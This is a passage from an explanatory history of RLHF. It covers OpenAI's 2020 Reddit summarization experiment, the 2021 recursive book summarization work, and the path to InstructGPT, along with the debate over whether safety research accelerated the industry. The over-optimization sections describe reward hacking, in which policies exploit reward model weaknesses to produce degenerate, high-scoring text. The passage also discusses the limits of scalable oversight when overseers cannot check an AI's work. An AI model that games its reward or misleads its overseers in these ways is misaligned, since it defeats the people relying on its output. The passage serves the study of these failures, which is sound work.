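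This charge is also harder to answer. Christiano can defend RLHF by saying that imitation would have done nearly as well, but no simple technique gives a small language model the abilities of a large one. He also can't completely separate the two kinds of work, because the safety team needed strong language models to practice on. He told Habryka that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. If he is right, RLHF deserves less of the blame for the boom, and the people who helped build the underlying models deserve more.

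## What the 2020 summarization experiment established

Christiano and Habryka disagree about how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT, but both assume that OpenAI had already made the method work on language. The main evidence for this is the Reddit experiment, which Stiennon and colleagues posted online on 2 September 2020. Their method differed little from the one that had produced the smart copiers a year earlier, but they used larger models, changed some training details, and took far more care over the human judgments.

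### Getting better judgments

The researchers started from a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts with TL;DRs. They removed duplicates, posts about graphic sex or suicide, and posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow. To reduce the effect of differences in length, they kept only posts whose TL;DR was 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). That left 123,169 posts. About two-thirds were about relationships, so the dataset is a narrow base for conclusions about language in general.

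About 80 contractors did the labeling, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and argued over their disagreements, then wrote instructions. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of examples. On some examples, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare labelers. The researchers also held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers.

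Labelers read both summaries of a post and wrote down what they thought each one meant before they saw the post itself. Reading the post first would have made ambiguous summaries harder to spot, because they are easy to understand once you know the story. Labelers then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and least to style.

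On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable, because labelers then chose among four summaries instead of two. But in 2019 labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, and that gap was gone in the 2020 experiment.

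The judgments were still noisy. Agreement fell to about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs. The reward model got worse when the team discarded the judgments that labelers were least sure of.

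The team collected comparisons in large batches and retrained its models between them. It trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on the full set of 64,832. These included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from a policy trained against the previous reward model. The team still followed the lesson of the Atari work, that people need to keep judging a program's output as it changes, but in a few large steps.

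### Turning choices into scores

Each reward model began as a copy of a supervised model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score that it gives to summary y of post x. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

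Suppose the model scores two summaries at 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeler will prefer the first summary. If the labeler does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler prefers the second, the difference becomes −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The correction to the scores is also almost three times as strong as in the first case, so the model learns more from the choices it failed to predict.

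The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. After training, the researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the reference summaries, the TL;DRs the posters had written, had an average score of zero.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). One of their test posts came from a 22-year-old who lived with a girlfriend and had fallen for a friend. A reward model scored the poster's own summary −1.66 and an RLHF model's summary 2.87. The formula converts that gap of 4.53 into a 99% chance that a labeler would prefer the RLHF summary. The 99% is not reliable, however, because Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' probabilities were not well calibrated.

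### Training against the scores

The policy also started as the supervised model, and PPO then trained it on a million practice summaries. The reward for each was the score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y when given post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model would write it. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from that model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their final models.

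A sensible summary of a post might score 2.0 and be 20 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 and the reward is 1.85. Another summary of the same post might be a strange piece of text that the reward model overrates. It scores 3.0, but the supervised model would almost never have written it.

| Summary | Score | Likelihood compared with the supervised model | Reward if β = 0.05 | Reward if β = 0.01 |
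|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2.0 | 20 times | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Strange | 3.0 | 1 trillion times | 1.62 | 2.72 |

With β at 0.05 the sensible summary earns more, and with β at 0.01 the strange one does.

The logarithm in the formula, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved. It was 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. A divergence of 14 means that a typical summary had become about 1.2 million times as likely as before, but over 48 tokens that makes each token only about a third more likely. The penalty also discourages the policy from writing every summary in the same way.

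The reward model scores only finished summaries, so PPO uses a second component, the value function, to estimate partway through how well a summary is likely to score. In 2019 the value function shared a network with the policy, which meant that updates intended for the value function could damage the policy's language ability early in training. In 2020 the team gave the value function its own network. In a direct test, separate networks produced clearly higher rewards but needed more memory.

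### What labelers preferred

The researchers had the models summarize posts from outside the training set, and labelers compared the results with the reference summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 70%.

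This comparison matters for the later dispute because OpenAI concluded that, for a specific task, its procedure was more cost-effective than building a larger model. That is a commercial advantage, whatever the researchers' reasons for developing the procedure.

Some of the improvement came from length alone. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the limit. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how long the two summaries were, then used it to estimate their preferences at equal lengths. The larger model's 70% fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

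Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of its supervised counterpart's and 23% of the reference summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage of the post's important points. For example, one post was about a date at the beach. The supervised model wrote that the poster was going there with a girl he had met a few days ago, and asked what to bring. The RLHF model also included that it was his first date, that they would be cycling, and that he was nervous.

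The models also no longer copied most of their text. By one measure of overlap, 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries came from the post, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model.

The reference summaries are fairly easy to beat, because Reddit users write them quickly and for free. OpenAI said that its models had probably not reached human level. A commenter in an online thread about the announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raised a different problem, which was that, as far as they could tell, the same people judged the final models and made the comparisons used to train them. A model trained on someone's preferences will please that person more than a model that wasn't.

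The labelers' personal tastes probably don't explain the whole result, though the worry is reasonable. In the final tests, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, so they weren't rewarding quirks that only they liked. But the researchers had taught the labelers their own idea of a good summary, and people outside the project might have preferred something else.

Huang and colleagues replicated the result by training models of three sizes on OpenAI's published comparisons. Larger models did better, and GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred the best model's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The replication supports the training method more than the labeling, since it reused the original labels.

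### From Reddit to the news

The researchers then had their models summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised training on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised training on news | 300 | 5.40 |
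| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, supervised training on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because neither model had been trained to summarize news. RLHF raised the score by 0.84 points, although part of that gain came from length. The RLHF model nearly matched a model of the same size that had been trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. It had evidently learned something about summaries in general, not just what readers of relationship advice prefer.

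In the last row, nothing beat copying the opening of the article. The researchers checked 143 comparisons between these openings and the reference summaries. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening at least 3 points higher. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were the bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. So the labelers had judged sensibly, and the standard test for news summaries was poor.

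### What the reward model learned

To find out what limits a reward model's accuracy, the team trained seven models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the comparisons, predicted labelers' choices almost as well as another labeler could. These results gave a safety team with a limited labeling budget a good reason to want bigger models.

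The reward models were sensitive to small details that change a summary's meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the improved version 84% of the time.

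The reward models also had weaknesses. When the improved version of a summary was shorter than the original, the larger model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The larger model also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases. The smaller model favored summaries that included requests for advice. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for help, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller model scored the altered versions higher about two-thirds of the time.

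### Over-optimization

A policy optimized strongly enough against a reward model will exploit weaknesses like these. To find out how much optimization this takes, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries.

At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With further optimization, its scores kept rising, but labelers judged the summaries to be worse. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of reference summaries.

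The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250. For a 48-token summary, this means that the policy made each token about 180 times as likely, on average, as the supervised model did. Its summary of a post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Posts about a broken fridge, a forgotten password and a secretive girlfriend all got much the same rant, usually ending in "pls halp". The summaries still gave a rough idea of each post, but no labeler would have chosen them.

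It takes a lot of human judgments to measure this curve precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized against the smaller ones while tracking what the gold model thought. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. When they optimized by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true quality followed

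quality = d(a − bd)

with a and b fitted to the results. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, quality climbs to a peak of 1 when d is 2, then drops back to its starting level when d is 4. With reinforcement learning the formula was d(a − b log d), which has a similar hump but falls more slowly. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, and a larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one.

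Gao and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the reasons for the KL penalty. In their experiments, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one that had drifted the same distance without it. The penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their settings.

Quality improves slowly as comparisons are added. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which also used a large model in place of people, finds that achievable quality grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons can raise quality. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 64,832 to about 4.2 billion, would double log M and raise quality by a factor of only about 1.4.

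Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports much the same pattern across alignment techniques and model sizes. Huang and colleagues encountered it by accident when two training runs with their smallest model earned higher rewards than the others by omitting the spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

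### ROUGE fails the same test

Unlike learned scores, ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap, requires no human labeling, but it predicted labelers' preferences poorly. Given two summaries from the same supervised model, it agreed with labelers about which was better around 57% of the time. For summaries from an RLHF model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, so ROUGE was least useful for judging the best summaries. On Reddit posts, the RLHF models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though labelers preferred the RLHF models' summaries.

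Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE as an optimization target. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then did the same with their reward models. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality. So over-optimization also happens with ROUGE, and the reward models could be optimized further before they failed.

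### Costs and missing comparisons

Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and researchers also spent a lot of time checking quality. The team said it couldn't afford to have labelers write an equally expensive set of good demonstrations for a supervised model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons were a better use of labelers' time.

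The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of human comparisons from the benefit of reinforcement learning. The commenter who worried about the labelers pointed out that these are two different ideas. People can use a reward model without PPO, and PPO can maximize a score that has nothing to do with human preferences. The researchers found that picking the highest-scoring of many summaries from the supervised model gave about the same quality as PPO when the average reward was equal. This method takes little compute in training but a lot in a product, because the model has to write many versions of every answer.

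*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which also published the four reviewers' reports. The reviewers raised no major objections to the results, but two thought the method contained little or nothing new. One noted that most researchers could never afford the computing, and wanted more comparisons with other teams' summarizers. Another asked whether anyone had tested collecting labelers' comparisons in batches against collecting them continuously. Nobody had, but in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had found that labelers preferred a Reddit summarizer trained with continuous collection 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries. Retraining between batches may avoid that problem, but the 2020 team changed so many things at once that it is hard to know which helped.

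A fourth reviewer first scored the paper 2, largely because it was hard to follow, then raised the score to 6 and apologized for having "completely underestimated this work". In its summary of the decision, NeurIPS acknowledged "little technical novelty" but expected the results to set a new standard for summarization.

The reviewers' main complaint was that little in the method was new. If the ingredients were already public, the team's contribution was to show that careful work and larger models were enough. That kind of evidence persuades companies to invest, which supports Christiano's critics. But somebody else could also have put together a method with so little new in it, which supports Christiano.

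### Dialogue, persuasion and jobs

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were mainly motivated by the benefits of making machine-learning systems do what their designers intend. As an example of a system that already failed to do so, they cited YouTube's recommendations, which had promoted clickbait because they optimized a crude measure of what viewers wanted.

The researchers expected the method to work for any task in which people can compare outputs. They listed dialogue first, followed by translation, question answering, speech and music.

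"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also warned that someone could train a model to manipulate people's beliefs, make people dependent on it, or produce hateful text aimed at particular individuals, and said there were "few obvious solutions" to such misuse. The paper predicted that more capable models would put people out of work. It also warned that summaries of Reddit posts could reproduce the posters' prejudices, and recommended studying the harms before putting such models into products.

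The researchers were also uneasy about who decides what counts as good. In this experiment they used their own taste as the standard, which they thought acceptable for summaries. On questions where people disagree, they wanted the affected groups to help define good behavior and to work as labelers.

Their discussion of harms doesn't mention the one that later critics cared about most, that better-behaved models might speed up the whole industry.

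### Posts that labelers could read

All of these results come from a task that people could judge for themselves. No post was longer than 512 tokens, or roughly a page. Labelers read each summary before the post, but they had the post in front of them when they made their choice and could check every claim against it. That made it possible to notice that the reward model was overrating the over-optimized summaries.

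The experiment provides little evidence about cases where the people are wrong as well, though there are hints that judging gets harder as summaries improve. Labelers agreed with each other about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the larger RLHF model. The second figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way, but it makes sense that two good summaries are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones, even for someone who has just read the post.

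The researchers left for future work the problem of checking answers that take a lot of research to verify, and suggested training AI systems to help people do it. A year later they tried this on books, which take hours to read. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes that project as the company's "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques", and mentions the Reddit experiment only as the earlier success with short texts.

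## What the 2021 book experiment showed about judging unread texts

OpenAI's labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it. This made it impractical for the company to collect judgments of book summaries the way it had for Reddit summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the model do most of the reading instead. Labelers judging a summary of a long stretch of a book usually had only the model's own summaries of shorter passages to check it against.

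Christiano and Leike managed the project, and many of the labelers had worked on the Reddit experiment. The team was interested in scalable oversight, and gave summarizing a whole field of research as an example of a task that people would struggle to judge. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader said they had assumed the motive was to make models more capable, as usual. A commenter writing as a team member replied that the project was mainly a first experiment in scalable oversight.

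### Splitting a task until people can judge the pieces

The method depends on task decomposition, which means splitting a hard task into easier ones and combining the results. Someone who wants a report on ways to fight climate change might first ask for a list of the most promising ones. To get that list, they might ask how much reducing food waste would help. If they keep splitting the questions, they eventually reach ones that a person can answer or check.

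The team drew on two proposals from 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out one of them, iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to several copies of an AI system and combining the replies. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person never has to see all the material. Given a hundred-page design document, they can keep splitting a question until each piece depends on a single fact.

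Christiano and colleagues tested this only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, with a program doing the splitting instead of a person. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But the researchers acknowledged that the tests didn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

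The other proposal was recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help with the judging. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike wrote with several colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to train an AI to write fantasy novels but can't read every draft. Assistants trained on easier tasks summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, and the person uses their reports to judge the novel. The assistants have to cover everything that matters, because the AI novelist could become arbitrarily bad at anything nobody assesses. Leike and his colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the system it helped to judge.

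Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of both amplification and recursive reward modeling. They simplified amplification by using a fixed program to split the task, and they trained on the smallest pieces first. Their method also differed from recursive reward modeling, where the person judging a novel can still open it, because the labelers in the book experiment worked from summaries instead of the book.

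Some evidence already suggested that judging a text in pieces is hard. The research nonprofit Ought (2020) had experts read Roger Ebert's movie reviews and make a clearly true or clearly false claim about each one. The expert who made a claim supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other people then judged single steps of these arguments without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to hold.

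People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of them true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. This result overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Those rules gave an accuracy of 69%, but other reasonable rules gave as little as 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

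One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those quotations couldn't tell that he meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute it. Evidence in a novel can be scattered much more widely than in Ebert's reviews, which were about a page long.

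### From 200 passages to one summary

To summarize a book, a program first cuts it into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 summarizes each passage. The program then joins the summaries of 10 to 13 neighboring passages, and the same model summarizes the result. These steps repeat with larger and larger groups until one summary is left.

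A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense by itself, so the model also received its own summaries of what came before, as many as would fit. It could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, never more than a small part of the book.

An average book has about 200 passages, which form about 20 sections. The program joins up to eight section summaries at a time, so 20 sections make about three parts, which it then combines in one more step.

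| What the model summarizes | Number per book | What it reads each time | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Section | about 20 | 10–13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Part | about 3 | up to 8 section summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the part summaries | 384 tokens |

The book is about 120,000 tokens long. If every summary were as long as the rules allowed, the passage summaries would total 25,600 tokens, the section summaries 3,840 and the part summaries 1,152. The final summary would be about one three-hundredth as long as the book.

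A play is shorter and needs one fewer step. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the word counts from OpenAI's online demonstration with *Romeo and Juliet*. The model reduced 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words. Anyone who doubts a statement in that summary can trace it back to the lines it came from.

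### Fifteen minutes instead of thirteen hours

The training followed the Reddit experiment closely, except that labelers wrote the demonstrations themselves. Because length had caused trouble earlier, the team asked labelers how good each summary was for its length, and length then made no significant difference to the ratings.

For a single passage, a labeler spent about two and a half minutes reading, then four minutes writing a summary or a minute and a half comparing two. Across all the levels, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 50 times as long. Wu and colleagues calculated that in the time their labelers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books. The team also used the timings for demonstrations and comparisons to test which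 was the better use of labelers' time.

The time saved also grows with the length of the text. A book eight times as long would need about one more level of summaries, but each judgment would still take about 15 minutes. Scalable oversight needs a method with this property, because otherwise checking an AI's work takes longer as the work gets larger. But a quick judgment is useful only if it is close enough to the one a reader of the whole book would make.

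### What the labelers had in front of them

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had just summarized. At the lowest level, that text was a passage from the book, so labelers could check every statement, as they had with Reddit posts. At every higher level, it was a set of model-written summaries, and the team told labelers to consider only how well the new summary reflected those summaries, even if they misrepresented the book.

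This means that once a mistake gets into a passage summary, nobody further up can catch it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who read this passage summary would have no reason to doubt it, and would probably want the proposal in the section summary too, because a marriage proposal is an important event and a dance usually isn't. Labelers might even mark down a summary that got the story right, since it would contradict the text they had been told to trust.

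A reader of OpenAI's examples found a similar mistake in the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, which had Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet. In the play, he buys it to kill himself and says he must use it at Juliet's grave. The model apparently misread those lines and carried the error through successive summaries to the final one.

The team had considered letting labelers consult the book. Labelers could then have looked up anything that seemed confused or contradictory, and the summaries would have helped them judge, as in recursive reward modeling. Wu and colleagues found this appealing, but their models could not read enough text at once, and this approach would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder. Access to the text would have prevented some mistakes, but it might not have caught the marriage proposal, because people look things up when something seems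 wrong, and a marriage proposal is plausible in a Jane Austen novel.

### Forty books that people did read

To judge the summaries, the team needed people who had read the books. It also needed books the model didn't already know. GPT-3 had learned so much about famous stories that it matched or beat the best published systems on most measures of a standard test about books and films, without seeing a summary of any of them. When the researchers renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still wrote "Voldemort".

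OpenAI's researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it. Each then rated the models' summaries, and the other labeler's, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better.

The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. OpenAI said human-written summaries averaged about 6. The model's average was well below that. Each model summarized every book three times, with the text cut up differently each time, but 5% of those summaries is still only about half a dozen.

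One of the successes was a summary of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. Readers rated it 6.0 on average, compared with 6.7 for the best summary written by a person. A summary of *In an Instant* got 2.0. That novel's narrator, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. The model wrote that the crash killed her friend Mo, but later described Mo at a wedding, noticing that her mother was standing alone.

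Labelers most often reported that the model confused characters. It sometimes gave the main character the name of a minor one, or even the author's name. It also tended to list events without conveying what the story was about, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model gave too much space to the early chapters and handled flashbacks badly. Nonfiction was easier, and all six nonfiction books ranked in the top 11 of the 40 books by the average rating of the models' summaries.

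At the largest size, the models trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback did significantly better than the one that had only imitated demonstrations. One of the imitating model's summaries of *Dear Edward* kept repeating the same sentence about the boy's fame until it ended. Feedback from people who had not read the books therefore improved the summaries, in the opinion of people who had. This is the experiment's best evidence that people can supervise a model without reading the whole book, but much of the feedback was on single passages, which the labelers had read.

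### How mistakes build up

Readers of the books gave the final summaries significantly lower scores than labelers had given at any single level. Mistakes at each level had added up. If, for example, every summary kept 90% of the important points in the text it covered, about 66% of the book's important points would be left after four levels, although each labeler would have seen a summary that was 90% complete.

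Training made this harder to correct because the model learned to combine summaries that an earlier version had written. As the model changed, its summaries changed too, so it kept having to combine text unlike what it had practiced on. Labelers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their judgments became less reliable at the levels where mistakes had piled up. But further training on passages generally improved the section summaries.

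The book experiment therefore gives a discouraging answer, at least for this design, to the question Leike and his colleagues left open in 2018. They hoped the process could correct itself, for instance by training some systems to look for the mistakes of others. The experiment included no such mechanism, so it doesn't rule out that self-correction could work.

Some information is lost even if nobody makes a mistake. A detail in the second chapter of a mystery may matter only when the detective explains it in the last. Love or resentment may build up through dozens of small remarks, each too minor to include in a passage summary, even though together they are what the book is about. The model writing the final summary can't recover what the passage summaries left out.

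A better way of splitting the task might let the model ask questions. If a character reappears after a long absence, a model summarizing the later chapter could ask who they are and get an answer from one that had read the earlier chapter. The researchers tried a simpler method on a small scale, running the whole process again with a question attached at every step. The final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries, but the model had to go through the entire book again for each question. The commenter from the team wrote that, in retrospect, they should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task.

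### The puzzle of the full tree

Wu and colleagues first trained their models on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, then added the summary that combined them. Once the models did reasonably well on this section, the team trained them on what it called the full tree, which included passages and summaries from every part of the book and every level.

Models trained only on opening sections summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, even though the full tree included practice on the tasks the models had found hardest. The last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it.

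The researchers considered several explanations. They had done little tuning at that size because each run cost so much. Judgments at the higher levels may have been too noisy to learn from. Or the training may have had the wrong balance, since passages made up only about a third of the practice tasks but nearly all of the work in summarizing a real book. But this last idea doesn't explain why the final model had become worse at every level, including the higher ones that it had practiced more. The reward model didn't seem to have deteriorated much. The team had no good explanation and could not rule out a programming error or bad luck.

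The unexplained failure weakens the case that training at the higher levels worked here, though it doesn't prove that such training can't work. An opening section contains at most about 7,800 tokens, and at two and a half minutes a passage, a labeler could read all of it in about half an hour. The models trained only on opening sections therefore learned to summarize whole books without anyone judging a summary of more than half an hour's reading. They learned to summarize passages and small groups of summaries, then applied that skill at the higher levels, where they did about as well as models that had received human feedback there.

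That is encouraging, because oversight becomes much easier if a model learns to perform well on work that people can check and still performs well on work that they can't. But this experiment was an easy test, because combining summaries is very similar to summarizing a passage. Other hard tasks don't divide into smaller versions of the same task. For example, an AI that has learned to check the figures in an economic plan may still be unable to tell whether the plan is wise.

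### Comparing readers with non-readers

Wu and colleagues wrote that labelers could supervise and evaluate the models quickly without having read the whole books. They showed that this was quick, but they did not test its accuracy by comparing judgments from people who had and had not read the book. One group could have judged pairs of final summaries after reading the book, while another judged the same pairs from the part summaries alone. The researchers could then have counted how often the groups agreed.

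The gap in scores suggests that non-readers are too generous, but this matters less than it seems because reward models learn only from comparisons. If non-readers overrate both summaries, it makes no difference. Both summaries in a pair came from the same input, and a labeler could often tell which was clearer or more complete even if the input was partly wrong. The non-readers may well have picked the better summary most of the time, but they could not teach the model to avoid mistakes that were already in the input.

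The experiment also doesn't show how much this shortcut lowered the quality of the summaries. To measure this, the team would have needed a model trained on the judgments of people who had read the books. The team thought this infeasible because the reading would have taken too long and a model would have struggled to learn from such long texts. The commenter from the team expected the method to produce worse summaries than direct training on whole books, and saw it as a baseline for better methods to improve on.

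The labelers also had an easier job than the people who would have to oversee a very capable AI. The model rarely gained anything by misleading them. It was rewarded for each summary separately, so it earned nothing extra if a false but exciting passage summary later made the book summary more appealing. For the same reason, nothing encouraged it to keep a detail that would become important later. The model mixed up characters in popular novels, and anyone who read the book could see its mistakes even though the labelers couldn't. It was therefore no use for studying the hardest case for oversight, an AI whose work even the best-informed person can't judge.

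The results bear on the argument over whether safety research sped up the industry. Habryka complained that RLHF made models easier to sell. The book summaries were not ready to sell, and the researchers warned against using them where accuracy mattered. They also recognized that a method for training models on harder tasks would amplify both the benefits and the risks that the Reddit paper had described. If the method had worked better, it would have been more useful for oversight, but companies could also have used it to train their models on work that nobody has time to check.

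## How the method moved from summaries to InstructGPT

Christiano wrote that the 2020 Reddit paper polished RLHF until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some of his team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe, one of the paper's authors, came to lead this effort, which split off into a separate team and resulted in InstructGPT. The book experiment grew out of a parallel line of work on tasks where people need an AI's help.

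If the method was ready in 2020, Habryka has a good case that safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling language models. InstructGPT is the best test of whether it was ready, because OpenAI described in detail what it took from the summarization work and what it had to add.

### A research team with customers

Long Ouyang, who worked on both summarization papers, recounted this history in a talk for Scale AI, the company that recruited some of the labelers. Andresen (2022) reports in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* that Ouyang said human feedback had been "just a research direction" for a while before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. The company was about to launch its API, the paid service through which developers send text to its models, when a teammate suggested making the models easier to use. Ouyang said that making the original models reliable enough for a commercial application took a surprising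 amount of work, and that sometimes it couldn't be done.

OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, about three months before it published the Reddit results. Someone on the team was therefore thinking about products while it finished the research, so Christiano probably simplifies the order of events a little.

While advertising for engineers to join his team, Christiano also wrote that because GPT-3 was already in the API, "its misalignment matters to OpenAI's bottom line". He added that he considered the work "the real thing" rather than a warm-up problem. This seems to conflict with his 2023 claim that RLHF was not very important to the bottom line, but both can be true if, as he believes, imitating good examples would have fixed most of the misalignment.

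*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and results. Its 20 authors include four of the Reddit paper's nine authors and five of the book paper's seven. Those five (Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe, Leike and Christiano) are all primary authors, although Christiano had by then left for the Alignment Research Center. Another author, John Schulman, had led the development of PPO, and Christiano thinks Schulman's team later built ChatGPT.

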